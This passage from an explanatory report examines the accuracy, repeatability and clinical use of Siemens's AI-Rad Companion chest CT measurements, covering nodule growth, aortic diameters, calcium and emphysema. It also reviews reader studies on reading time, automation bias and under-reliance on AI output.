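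The software matches nodules between scans by position only, because comparing size or shape as well would tend to miss nodules that had changed. In Siemens's own test, it found 94.3% of the true pairs, and 99.1% of the pairs it made were right. It can match only nodules it detected on both scans, so a nodule missed on the first may look new on the second.

For each pair, the software colour-codes the change in diameter. Growth of 20% or more is red, shrinkage of 30% or more is green, and anything between is yellow, meaning stable. Siemens took these limits from RECIST, a set of rules for judging whether tumours respond to treatment, and they are poorly suited to small nodules.

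Suppose the 66-year-old smoker with the cough has a round 6 mm nodule that measures 7 mm three months later. The diameter has grown by 17%, so the software colours it yellow. But volume grows with the cube of the diameter, and $(7/6)^3$ is about 1.59. The nodule has gone from 113 to 180 mm³, an increase of 59%. Its volume doubling time, the time it would take to double at this rate, is

$$\text{VDT} = t \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (V_2/V_1)} = 90 \times \frac{0.693}{0.462} \approx 135 \text{ days}$$

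where $t$ is the time between the scans and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two volumes. *AI performance for nodule volume doubling time in the follow-up* (2026) used a common screening rule, which refers people whose largest nodule has a solid part of at least 100 mm³ and a doubling time of 400 days or less. If the smoker's nodule is solid, it clearly meets that rule. AI-Rad Companion also reports the doubling time when a nodule has grown, so the reader should use that figure instead of the colour.

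That study tested software on 939 follow-up scans from the UK trial. At three months, the expert panel found 11 people who needed referral. The software missed one of them, while individual human readers missed between 18% and 64%. But the software wrongly flagged 28 of the 361 people scanned at three months, compared with 5 of the 578 scanned at twelve months. A nodule whose volume doubles in 400 days grows only about 5% in diameter over 90 days, from 6.0 to 6.3 mm, so a tiny error in the outline can look like dangerous growth.

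### Where the errors fall

Region growing relies on dark lung around the nodule. Where the nodule touches a vessel or the chest wall, the brightness hardly changes, so the outline can spread into the neighbouring structure or cut off part of the nodule. On the overlay, this appears as a tail along the vessel or a flat edge against the wall. The software also places false marks in these areas. In the study by Chamberlin and colleagues, it marked fat just outside the lung and bony spurs on the spine. One of the current version's filters is partly meant to catch these structures.

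**Part-solid nodules** have two edges, one around the solid core and one around the surrounding haze. If the outline follows the haze on one scan and the core on the next, the nodule will seem to shrink. A core that grows inside unchanged haze may not change the total volume, although the core is the more worrying part.

These nodules are common among cancers found by screening. In Stockholm, 9 of the 15 cancers were part-solid. Grundberg and colleagues write that AI-Rad Companion detects only solid nodules and the solid part of part-solid ones, but Siemens lists all three types in its white paper. The two sources may describe different versions, so a hospital should check what its own version detects before it takes an empty nodule list as reassurance that a scan shows no hazy lesions.

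**Scarring, collapse and infection.** Chamberlin's false marks also included small areas of collapsed or infected lung, because these form dense lumps beside normal or emphysematous lung. Scars can look the same, but scrolling through the neighbouring slices often helps, since a scar tends to stretch into a band while a nodule stays compact. Infection may only be recognised when a later scan shows that it has gone.

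**Harmless nodules.** A nodule that the software marks correctly may need no treatment, but someone still has to decide whether it does. Perifissural nodules, which lie against the thin folds between the lobes, are usually small lymph nodes. The software in the UK trial could not recognise them as benign. Jiang and colleagues found 57 typical perifissural nodules of at least 100 mm³, and none was cancer. These nodules were the only reason for a radiologist to review the scan in 1.9% of participants, so most of the extra reading came from other nodules.

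In a randomised trial in Seoul, *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues assigned 911 people having a health check to a reading with or without Coreline's nodule software. Radiologists reported nodules in 52.9% of people with the software and 32.6% without it. The share recommended for a follow-up scan roughly doubled, from 7.4% without the software to 15.3% with it. Nobody in either group had a lung cancer diagnosis after about seven months, though slow-growing cancers could still appear later.

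## Telling real change from measurement error between two scans

Many patients with a nodule, a wide aorta or emphysema have another scan months or years later. The software's second set of measurements would differ slightly from the first even if nothing in the patient had changed, because position, depth of breath, phase of the heartbeat and image noise all vary between scans. To judge whether an aorta has grown, a clinician needs to know how large these chance differences usually are.

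### Why agreement with experts does not settle this

Part of the software's error is the same every time it measures a given patient, and part changes from scan to scan. If the software includes the vessel wall on both scans, both diameters are too large by about the same amount, and the measured growth is still right. If it tilts the measuring plane on only one scan, the measured growth is wrong. Comparing the software with an expert on a single scan does not separate the two kinds of error.

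Comparing software with a reader on the same scan can make follow-up look less or more reliable than it is. Aortic diameters from two scans of the same person can agree more closely than the 4.0 mm that Hamelink and colleagues found between software and reader, because the reader's error is no longer involved and the software's constant errors cancel. For calcium, the software agreed very well with manual scores of the same scans, but the blur will differ on the next scan, which can change the score.

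Researchers measure the part of the error that varies between scans by scanning people twice, close enough together that their anatomy should not have changed, and running the software on both scans. A gap of a few minutes would be ideal, but the extra radiation is hard to justify. The two main studies of AI-Rad Companion instead used people who had a follow-up scan for a lung nodule after about three or four months. Any real change in that time counts as error, so the software may look slightly worse than it is. Ye, Lim and Huang (2022), in *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers*, point out that this design cannot detect a constant bias, so comparisons with experts are still necessary.

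### The repeatability coefficient

The repeatability coefficient (RC) is the difference that 95% of unchanged patients stay within. QIBA (2017), an imaging standards group of the Radiological Society of North America, defines it as

$$\text{RC} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times s_w \approx 2.77\, s_w$$

where $s_w$ is the standard deviation of repeated measurements in one unchanged person. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both measurements contain error. When everyone has two scans, $s_w$ equals the standard deviation of the differences, $s_d$, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, as *EQUIP-RPT* (2026), a framework for testing imaging measurements, sets out. The coefficient is then simply $1.96\, s_d$.

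*Generalizing imaging biomarker repeatability studies using Bayesian inference* (2025) treats a change larger than the coefficient as statistically significant at the 5% level. A smaller change does not show that the patient is stable. If an aorta has grown by exactly the coefficient, the measured growth will be smaller than the coefficient about half the time.

The 5% also applies to each measurement separately. If a results table listed nine aortic diameters and their errors were independent, at least one diameter would exceed its limit in $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%, of unchanged patients. Errors at neighbouring positions are partly related, so the true figure is probably lower, but an apparent change at one position out of nine is still weak evidence of growth.

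### ImaLife: 632 people scanned twice

*Repeatability of AI-based, automatic measurement of vertebral and cardiovascular imaging biomarkers*, published in January 2025, used scans from ImaLife, a Dutch population study. Of 12,128 participants, it included the 632 who had a usable second scan because of a nodule of 100 to 300 mm³, on average 3.9 months after the first. All scans were low-dose and without contrast, and used the same model of fast Siemens scanner, 1 mm slices and a soft kernel. A January 2023 prototype of AI-Rad Companion made the measurements.

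A technical physician checked every outline without seeing the measurements from the same person's other scan. The team compared the measurements only if the outlines on both scans were accurate or had errors too small to matter clinically.

| Measurement | Adequate on both scans | Average difference between scans |
|---|---|---|
| Sinotubular junction | 65.2% | 0.7 mm |
| Mid-ascending aorta | 99.0% | 0.7 mm |
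| Start of the arch | 80.1% | 0.8 mm |
| Middle of the arch | 94.9% | 0.6 mm |
| Start of the descending aorta | 98.1% | 0.7 mm |
| Mid-descending aorta | 99.4% | 0.7 mm |
| Aorta at the diaphragm | 79.3% | 0.9 mm |
| Heart volume | 53.5% | 59 ml |
| Calcium volume | 86.0% | 11 mm³ (median) |

The differences in the right-hand column exclude every pair of scans with a failed outline. This removed more than a third of the participants at the sinotubular junction, mostly because the software had set the measuring plane at the wrong angle. It removed almost half for heart volume, usually because the software had included fat outside the heart. A clinic that doesn't check the outlines should expect larger differences than these.

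The software also failed more often to outline calcium adequately in patients who had more of it. The median calcium volume was 39 mm³ in people with adequate outlines on both scans, but 419 mm³ in those with an adequate outline on only one. The software often left out large deposits in the left main and left anterior descending arteries. The team also excluded 26 people with stents or bypass surgery.

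The ImaLife scanner moves the patient through so quickly that the heart's motion causes little blur, so the team expects calcium volumes to vary more on standard scanners.

### How much an aorta must grow

The ImaLife paper does not publish repeatability coefficients, but they can be calculated for the aorta. In the middle of the ascending aorta, the size of the difference averaged 0.7 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.6 mm. If the software did not measure systematically higher on one of the two scans, then

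$$s_d = \sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.92 \text{ mm} \qquad \text{RC} = 1.96 \times 0.92 \approx 1.8 \text{ mm}$$

An increase from 42 to 43 mm is therefore well within the measurement error, while an increase from 42 to 45 mm probably reflects real growth, provided both outlines are good and the second scan used the same settings. The same calculation gives 2.5 mm at the diaphragm and about 163 ml for the heart, a fifth of the average heart volume in the study.

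The limit is useful because doctors act on growth of a similar size. The ImaLife paper cites growth of 3 mm a year in two consecutive years, or 5 mm in one year, as a reason to consider surgery on an ascending aorta narrower than 55 mm. A single comparison would detect true growth of 3 mm about 90% of the time with a coefficient of 1.8 mm, but only about 60% of the time with a coefficient of 2.6 mm. Requiring growth in two consecutive years helps to rule out error, because an aorta that measures too wide by chance one year will usually measure narrower the next.

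### Calcium: an excellent ICC and large differences

In ImaLife, calcium volume had an ICC of 0.973, which the paper classes as excellent. But the median difference between the volumes from a person's two scans was 28.5% of their average. In a quarter of people, the difference was 69.5% or more, so one volume was at least twice the other.

Both results are correct because calcium volumes differ widely between people. If their standard deviation is 300 mm³, an ICC of 0.973 corresponds to a measurement error with a standard deviation of 50 mm³, which is more than the median person's calcium volume. The software can reliably distinguish a person with 30 mm³ from one with 1,000 mm³, but it cannot reliably detect an increase from 30 to 50 mm³ in one person over a year.

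The categories, which had the same cut-offs as Siemens's default, were also unstable at the low end.

| First scan | Second scan: below 10 mm³ | 10–99 | 100–499 | 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 mm³ (107 people) | 67 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–99 (262) | 28 | 219 | 14 | 1 |
| 100–499 (118) | 0 | 6 | 108 | 4 |
| 500 or more (33) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 28 |

Of the 107 people with less than 10 mm³ of calcium on the first scan, 40 had more than that on the second. New calcium cannot explain most of these increases, because 28 other people went from above 10 mm³ to below it, and calcium rarely disappears in four months. A patient who moves from the lowest category to the next has not necessarily developed heart disease since the last scan.

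Classification was more consistent at the 100 mm³ limit, with 96% of people on the same side of it both times. Overall, 81.2% of people stayed in the same category, but consistency differed greatly between the limits.

### NELSON: older scanners and a larger group

*Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans*, published in June 2026, repeated the test on 1,436 Dutch participants in the NELSON trial. All were current or former heavy smokers, and 86% were men. Each had two scans at most 120 days apart (85 on average), on 16-slice Siemens and Philips scanners from the 2000s. Some of the authors worked for Siemens Healthineers.

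The team measured emphysema with a separate prototype that filtered out some of the noise, and everything else with version VA40 of the cloud product. The ImaLife coefficients in the table are calculated as above.

| Measurement | Average difference, NELSON | Coefficient, NELSON | Coefficient, ImaLife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest ascending aorta | 0.8 mm | 2.5 mm | Not measured |
| Widest descending aorta | 0.7 mm | 2.1 mm | Not measured |
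| Sinotubular junction | 1.5 mm | 4.2 mm | 1.8 mm |
| Mid-ascending aorta | 0.9 mm | 2.6 mm | 1.8 mm |
| Start of the arch | 1.0 mm | 2.8 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Middle of the arch | 0.8 mm | 2.2 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Start of the descending aorta | 0.8 mm | 2.5 mm | 1.8 mm |
| Mid-descending aorta | 0.7 mm | 2.0 mm | 1.8 mm |
| Aorta at the diaphragm | 0.9 mm | 2.5 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Calcium volume | 26 mm³ (median) | 337 mm³ | Not published |
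| LAV% | 0.8 points (median) | 4.5 points | Not measured |

At most aortic positions, the NELSON limits are up to 0.8 mm wider than those from ImaLife, which the NELSON team attributes to older scanners. The gap is larger at the sinotubular junction, and differences in quality checking probably explain much of it. The ImaLife reader checked every outline and rejected at least one measurement in 35% of the scan pairs at that position. The NELSON team checked only measurements it had flagged as possibly wrong and excluded just 0.6% of the pairs there, so many tilted planes may have remained in its data. For a clinic that checks outlines only when a number looks odd, the NELSON limit of 4.2 mm at this position is more realistic.

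Neither study gives a limit for the sinuses of Valsalva, the position that produced the most alarms in Basel. The ImaLife team left out that position because the software had agreed poorly with human readers on it.

For calcium, the median relative difference was 29.5%, almost the same as in ImaLife. The coefficient of 337 mm³ is hard to use because it exceeds the total calcium volume of three quarters of the participants. The error also grows with the amount of calcium, so a single limit in mm³ does not suit everyone. When error grows this way, Ye and colleagues recommend expressing it as a percentage of the measurement, but neither study reports a percentage limit. Until one does, a clinician should not take even a doubling of a small volume as proof of progression.

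In NELSON, the software put 97.6% of people on the same side of 45 mm at both scans, mainly because few had an aorta near that width. The published percentages are consistent with 60 people measuring above 45 mm on the first scan, 21 of whom measured 45 mm or less on the second. Some people measure just above a limit because the first measurement was too high by chance, so a lower measurement on the next scan is common and does not mean that the aorta has shrunk.

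### Emphysema: what else can change the number

The NELSON limit for LAV%, which applies only to the filtered prototype, is close to an earlier estimate from a pooled analysis of six repeat-scan studies from 2007 to 2012. In that analysis, described by San José Estépar and colleagues, LAV% had to rise by 3.7 percentage points to show progression with 95% confidence.

Emphysema usually progresses slowly, so the change in a single patient may take years to exceed either limit. San José Estépar and colleagues show an example of progression in which one patient's LAV% rose 4.6 points, from 5.25 to 9.87, over about five and a half years. Drug trials can detect smaller changes because they average over many patients.

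Much of the error comes from differences in how deeply the patient breathes in for each scan. The pooled analysis also covered the HU value below which the darkest 15% of the lung lies, and adjusting that value for lung volume narrowed its limit from 18 to 11 HU. San José Estépar and colleagues advise keeping the two lung volumes within 10% of each other, so a reader who has both volumes should compare them before comparing the LAV%.

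LAV% can also rise by more than the measurement error without any new emphysema. When a smoker quits, the lung becomes less dense, which can look like rapid progression. A flare-up of COPD can shift lung density in either direction. For trials, the recommended wait between a flare-up and a scan is four to six weeks.

### A new scanner, kernel or software version

All these limits assume that the hospital measured both scans in the same way. When something changes in between, QIBA replaces the repeatability coefficient with the wider reproducibility coefficient (RDC):

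$$\text{RDC} = 2.77\sqrt{s_w^2 + s_b^2}$$

Here $s_b$ is the standard deviation of the differences that the change of conditions adds. For the ascending aorta in ImaLife, $s_w$ is about 0.65 mm. If a change of scanner gives an $s_b$ of 1 mm, the limit rises from 1.8 to 3.3 mm.

Some changes in how scans are processed shift nearly all measurements in the same direction, and a wider limit alone does not correct for that. In Fischer's comparison, LAV% was 2 points higher on average with a lung kernel than with a soft one. If a hospital switches from the soft to the lung kernel between two scans, the chance that an unchanged patient exceeds the NELSON limit for an increase rises from 2.5% to about 14%. The opposite switch could hide real progression.

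Contrast has a similar effect on the aorta. According to the ImaLife paper, the ICC between measurements from scans just before and after contrast was 0.57 to 0.88 in the Bath patients, compared with 0.93 to 0.99 in ImaLife. The two groups differed, so contrast may not explain the whole gap.

Switching scanners changes the noise, the sharpness and sometimes the HU values, which affects LAV% more than aortic diameters. San José Estépar and colleagues recommend following emphysema on the same scanner, or at least the same model, and warn that a major hardware or software update can also change the results.

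The choice of analysis software matters more for some measurements than for others. For emphysema, San José Estépar and colleagues consider differences between programs small compared with those from the scan settings or the patient, as long as the programs use the same threshold. The differences can be larger for nodules. *Variation in Screening CT-Detected Nodule Volumetry as a Function of Size*, an older study, compared two programs on the same 171 stable nodules. For nodules under 4 mm, the changes in volume had a standard deviation of 20% with the first program and 60% with the second. For nodules of 6 to 9 mm, the figures were 15% and 9%. A repeatability coefficient therefore applies only to the program used to obtain it.

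Even an update to the same product can shift individual patients' results. The largest average error at any aortic position barely changed between the 2019 and 2023 clearances of AI-Rad Companion, but an average can stay the same while some patients' measured diameters increase and others' decrease.

### When to re-measure the old scan

In *Targeted screening for lung cancer with low radiation dose computed tomography* (2025), NHS England tells sites to keep using the same software to measure nodule volume. After an upgrade, sites must use the new version to re-measure nodules on the earlier scan as well as measure those on the follow-up scan, unless data show that the versions agree. Sites should also keep the slice thickness, slice spacing and reconstruction method the same where possible.

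The same rule makes sense for the other measurements. The old images are usually still in the archive, so re-measuring them needs no new radiation. However, it removes only differences caused by the software.

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Software version | Run the new version on the old images and compare the two new results |
| Kernel or slice thickness | Look for an archived series from the old scan that matches the new one, and measure both with the same version |
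| Scanner or radiation dose | Compare aortic diameters by hand on both scans, and treat the new LAV% and calcium volume as a new baseline |
| Contrast on only one scan | Measure the aorta by hand to the same edge on both scans, and do not compare calcium volume or LAV% |

A hospital can skip the re-measurement if the update did not change the relevant algorithm, as was the case for the calcium algorithm in the 2023 update. It can also compare the two versions by running both on the same old scans. QIBA advises using at least 35 patients for a reliable estimate of precision. Even with 35 patients, if the estimated limit is 2.0 mm, the true limit could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.6 mm.

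If the old scan gets a new value, the report should give both the original and revised values. Otherwise, the next reader will find two different diameters for the same scan, or will compare the new result with the old report and see growth that did not happen.

### A worked follow-up

Suppose the 66-year-old smoker with the cough stops smoking and has another scan a year later on the same scanner, with the same kernel and slice thickness. The hospital has updated the software in the meantime.

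| Measurement | First scan | Second scan | First scan, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest ascending aorta | 42 mm | 45 mm | 44 mm |
| Calcium volume, without the mitral valve | 87 mm³ | 120 mm³ | 87 mm³ |
| LAV% | 7 | 10 | 7 |

The aorta seems to have grown by 3 mm, more than the NELSON limit of 2.5 mm. Re-measuring the first scan reduces the growth to 1 mm, well within measurement error, so most of the apparent growth came from the update. The calcium volume has risen by 38% and crossed the 100 mm³ limit, but differences of that size are common in people whose calcium has not changed. LAV% has risen by 3 points, less than either published limit, and giving up smoking could explain some of the rise.

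The measured volume of his nodule rose by 59% in the first three months, from 113 to 180 mm³. QIBA's *Small Lung Nodule Assessment in CT Screening Profile* (2023) gives limits for solid nodules measured twice with the same scanner, reader and software. For a 6 mm nodule, the volume has to change by 80% before a reader can be 95% confident that the change is real, though the limit may be lower on newer scanners. By that standard, measurement error alone would make about one in thirteen unchanged nodules appear to grow by 59% or more. He would still qualify for referral under the screening rule, which is reasonable because a delay could be harmful if the nodule is cancer, but the report should describe the growth as probable rather than proven.

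## What happens when clinicians read with the software's output

Most of the accuracy figures so far describe AI-only measurement, which uses the software's number unchanged. In a hospital, a clinician sees the number and accepts, corrects or ignores it. The accuracy of this AI-assisted measurement depends on the clinician as well as the software.

Suppose the software is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. If readers correct a share $c$ of its errors and spoil a share $s$ of its correct results, the share of wrong final results is

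$$e(1-c) + (1-e)s$$

If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and readers accept every result, 10% of the final results are wrong. If readers correct 70% of the errors but spoil 3% of the correct results, 5.7% of the final results are wrong. Suspicious readers who correct 90% of the errors but spoil 15% of the correct results get 14.5% wrong, which is worse than the software alone. Researchers can find the software's error rate ($e$) by running it on stored scans, but they need an experiment with readers to find the share of errors corrected ($c$) and the share of correct results spoiled ($s$). Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output over one's own evidence, lowers $c$. Under-reliance, which means giving good output too little weight, raises $s$.

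### Two radiologists and 79 aortas

The most detailed test of AI-assisted measurement on chest CT comes from Juntendo University Hospital in Tokyo. Suzuki, Tomizawa and colleagues published it in September 2026 as *Evaluation of clinical performance of artificial intelligence-assisted measurement of thoracic aortic diameter*. It included 79 patients who had never had surgery on the thoracic aorta. Each had one scan with contrast and one without, both ungated. A cardiovascular imaging specialist with 15 years' experience and a resident with four measured 11 diameters per patient: the nine guideline positions and the widest points of the ascending and descending aorta.

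The radiologists measured every patient three times, with three-week breaks between readings. They measured the contrast scan by hand to provide the reference. They measured the non-contrast scan once by hand and once with the output of a Siemens research prototype in view. In the assisted reading, they judged the software's planes and diameters and then measured again themselves, rather than simply accepting its numbers. Clinicians in a busy clinic would probably check the output less carefully.

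The average error was about the same with the software (1.10 mm) and by hand (1.03 mm), and the small difference could be due to chance. The software did not make the measurements more accurate, but it did no harm on average, and both errors were below the team's limit of 1.5 mm. A single reader in another hospital would probably have larger errors, because the team averaged two radiologists' diameters before calculating the error. The same two radiologists also supplied the reference, so any consistent habits in how they measured cancelled out.

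Measurements made with the software were less accurate than manual ones in some cases. In the 16 patients with a dissection, the average error was 1.28 mm with the software and 1.01 mm by hand. At the widest point of the descending aorta, the average error across all patients was 0.96 mm with the software and 0.71 mm by hand. These differences are small and may be due to chance, since the team made many comparisons, but the largest single error also occurred at the widest point of the descending aorta.

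That patient, a 77-year-old woman, had two widenings in the descending aorta. The larger one was a pouch lined with thick clot. The software measured the pouch as too narrow and marked the other widening as the widest point. Both radiologists then measured by hand at the marked point instead of at the pouch, and the result was 14 mm off. Suzuki and colleagues found two other errors of about 5 mm or more, both in patients who also had thick clot at the site.

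No one could have detected this problem from the study's averages, because a single 14 mm error among 869 measurements (11 in each of 79 patients) raises the average by less than 0.02 mm.

### How much time the software saves

The specialist in Tokyo needed a median of 272 seconds per patient with the software and 496 seconds by hand. The resident needed 304 and 710 seconds. The software saved time because readers working by hand first had to plot the centre of the aorta and build a straightened view of it. The measuring itself took the specialist 239 seconds by hand, less than with the software. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that correcting misplaced planes took extra time.

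Rueckel, Reidler and colleagues found a similar time saving in *Artificial intelligence assistance improves reporting efficiency of thoracic aortic aneurysm CT follow-up* (2021). Three radiologists measured the aortas of 18 patients with an aneurysm, each of whom had two gated contrast scans. Measuring the aorta at nine positions on both scans took 13 minutes 1 second by hand and 4 minutes 46 seconds with prototype software from Siemens. The radiologists corrected 33.6% of the software's measurements, most often close to the heart. They always read without the software first, so practice may explain some of the time saved.

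Faster measurement could also make reports more complete. In 80% of the aneurysms that the original reports placed only in the ascending aorta, the full set of measurements showed that the root or arch was also wide.

Ordinary chest CT reading is a different task because radiologists rarely measure nine aortic diameters. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Chest CT Interpretation Times*, Yacoub, Varga-Szemes and colleagues (2022) randomised 390 outpatient scans to reading with or without AI-Rad Companion. Three cardiothoracic radiologists timed themselves with a stopwatch. They averaged 328 seconds with the software and 421 seconds without it, a 22% reduction.

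One radiologist saved 200 seconds per scan, while the other two saved 55 and 67. The overall averages don't quite match the statement that each radiologist read 65 scans in each group. Equal numbers would give averages of 340 seconds with the software and 447 without it, though the saving would be similar. The AuntMinnie headline *Adding AI to chest CT cuts an hour of daily interpretation time* fits only a heavy workload, because a radiologist who saves 93 seconds per scan would have to read about 39 scans a day to save an hour. The trial compared reading times but not the accuracy of the reports, and the radiologists knew which scans they were reading with the software.

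Müller, Raaschou and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Concurrent Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools on Radiologists Reading Time*, found no reduction in reading time with AI. An observer timed a consultant and a resident in Denmark as each read 25 non-contrast chest scans without an AI tool and 20 with one.

| Study and reader | Task | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki, specialist | 11 aortic diameters | 496 s | 272 s |
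| Suzuki, resident | 11 aortic diameters | 710 s | 304 s |
| Rueckel, three radiologists | Nine positions on two scans | 781 s | 286 s |
| Yacoub, three radiologists | Whole chest CT | 421 s | 328 s |
| Müller, consultant | Whole chest CT | 366 s | 380 s |
| Müller, resident | Whole chest CT | 370 s | 437 s |

Neither increase in reading time in Müller's study was statistically significant. The confidence intervals include savings of at most 57 seconds for the consultant and 28 seconds for the resident, so the tool is unlikely to save these two readers as much time as the average in Yacoub's study. But it led to extra findings that called for action in 5 of 40 scans, which is a reasonable benefit for a slightly longer reading.

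The software therefore saves the most time when the reader would otherwise have done the whole measurement by hand. A radiologist who would only have glanced at the aorta saves no time and has to check the software's outline as well. Siemens also had a stake in the three studies that found savings. Its employee Jonathan Sperl was an author of each, including the one by Yacoub and colleagues.

In lung cancer screening, the review *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection in CT lung* found that readers were faster with software, for example taking a median of 86 seconds instead of 160. They also placed more nodules in the categories that call for action (66% instead of 53% in one comparison, and 55% instead of 50% in another). None of these comparisons had a reference standard, so the extra nodules may have been harmless, like those in the Seoul trial. Each extra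 nodule also takes up time later, which the reading times don't include.

### Why closer agreement may not mean better measurements

In Rueckel's study, the average difference between readers' measurements of aortic diameter fell from 1.16 mm to 0.42 mm with the software. This helps in follow-up, where different radiologists often measure the earlier and later scans. But closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, because readers may accept the same wrong diameter from the software.

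A simple model shows how far agreement and accuracy can diverge. Suppose each reader moves a fraction $w$ of the way from their own measurement to the software's. If their errors are independent, with standard deviations of $\sigma_r$ for a reader and $\sigma_s$ for the software, the error of the final measurement has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{(1-w)^2\sigma_r^2 + w^2\sigma_s^2}$$

The Siemens figures discussed earlier suggest about 1.3 mm for a reader and 2 mm for the software.

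| Weight on the software | Typical difference between two readers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 mm | 1.3 mm |
| 0.3 | 1.3 mm | 1.1 mm |
| 0.64 | 0.7 mm | 1.4 mm |
| 1 | 0 mm | 2.0 mm |

Readers agree more closely as the weight given to the software increases, but their error is smallest at a weight of about 0.3. A weight of 0.64 would reduce the difference between readers by as much as in Rueckel's study, but would make their measurements slightly less accurate than unaided ones. Real readers tend to accept or redo a measurement instead of averaging, and the best weight would be higher for more accurate software. Rueckel's result therefore doesn't prove that accuracy either fell or improved.

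The Tokyo study measured both the agreement between readers and their error against a separate reference. The ICC between readers rose from 0.95 by hand to 0.97 with the software, but their average error did not fall.

### Readers who trust the software too much

The clearest experiments on automation bias come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

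| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong AI suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not include readings without AI. Some of these mammograms may have been harder to read, so the software may not have caused the whole drop.

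In the 2026 experiment *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed mammograms from 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

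False alarms did not reduce the readers' accuracy. On the 14 cases where the tool had marked something harmless, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The readers could examine a false mark and dismiss it, but they had no mark to direct them to a cancer the tool had missed. They also looked at those missed cancers slightly less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change seems too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity, so some readers may have seen the cancer and decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it.

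The tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in real screening. When the output is mostly good, it can help readers direct their attention. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a study by Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists read mammograms of 150 women. With AI support, they detected cancer more accurately overall and spent more time looking at real lesions.

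### Readers who give the software too little weight

In experiments on chest X-rays, radiologists made the opposite mistake and gave an AI model's predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, showed them the model's predicted probability of disease. This did not improve their performance on average, although information about the patient's history did. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves.

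To see why independence matters, suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia because of a faint shadow. An AI model also flags pneumonia, which it does four times as often in patients who have it as in those who don't. If the flag is independent evidence, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. But if the model reacted to the same shadow, the probability should stay close to 50%. Similarly, when the heartbeat makes the wall of the aorta look double, the radiologist and the software may both measure to the wrong edge, so their agreement is weak evidence that the diameter is right.

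*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found, in an experiment, that people stuck to their first assessment even when the AI was often more accurate. Its analysis of Agarwal's data gave similar results.

The same readers can rely on AI too much and too little. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) measured how far 140 radiologists' probability estimates were from the reference on a scale of 0 to 100. When the AI prediction was within 20 points of the reference, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by about 0.7 points. When the prediction was more than 80 points off, seeing it increased their error by about 17 points. Predictions this inaccurate were rare, but each one cancelled the benefit of about 25 good ones. The radiologists apparently could not reliably tell which predictions to trust.

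It is hard to predict which radiologists will benefit from AI. In Yu's study, years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not predict benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. Yu and colleagues show that measuring skill and benefit on the same cases can wrongly suggest that weaker radiologists gain more, because a radiologist who does badly on some cases by chance will usually do better on them next time, with or without AI. They avoided this error by measuring skill and benefit on different cases.

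In Singapore, by contrast, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* found that AI raised senior residents' sensitivity from 55.4% to 64.1%, but consultants' only from 68.5% to 70.5%. Residents with AI still found fewer cancers than consultants without it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless readers' mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to either a human or AI alone, and few to a human assisted by AI. This makes more sense for a yes-or-no diagnosis than for an aortic diameter, where a reader can see a misplaced measurement line and redraw it.

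### Reliance in everyday CT reading

Readers in experiments know that they are being tested and that no patient depends on the result. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) instead followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system as they read 117,063 real CT scans for suspected clots in the lung arteries. The radiologists agreed with the software in 97% of cases when it found no clot and in 84% when it flagged one.

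The radiologists rejected 30% of the alarms in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the alarms were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully. The study did not establish which, and only the first would be an improvement. Patients' death rates stayed about the same after the software was introduced, but they are too coarse a measure to settle the question.

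Some radiologists rejected half of the alarms and others almost none, even after years of use. Agreement was highest (91%) among those who opened a moderate share of the alarms by hovering over them. Those who rarely opened alarms and those who often opened them both agreed with 81%. The study's suggested explanation is that the first group was bypassing the software while the second was checking it closely. A hospital could not distinguish these two groups by their agreement rate alone.

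### Reading the scan first or seeing the results from the start

Siemens offers two reading orders. The one in which clinicians read the scan before seeing the software's results should protect better against automation bias, but the evidence suggests that just looking at the scan first is not enough.

In 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. They had to open each X-ray first, and the advice appeared only when they said they were ready, but they did not have to commit to a diagnosis before seeing it. They made the right diagnosis in 85% to 93% of cases when the advice was correct, depending on how it was explained, and in only 24% to 26% when it was wrong.

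Writing down an opinion before seeing the output is a stronger safeguard against over-reliance, but it may increase under-reliance. People in the experiments on belief updating stuck to their first assessment when the AI was right.

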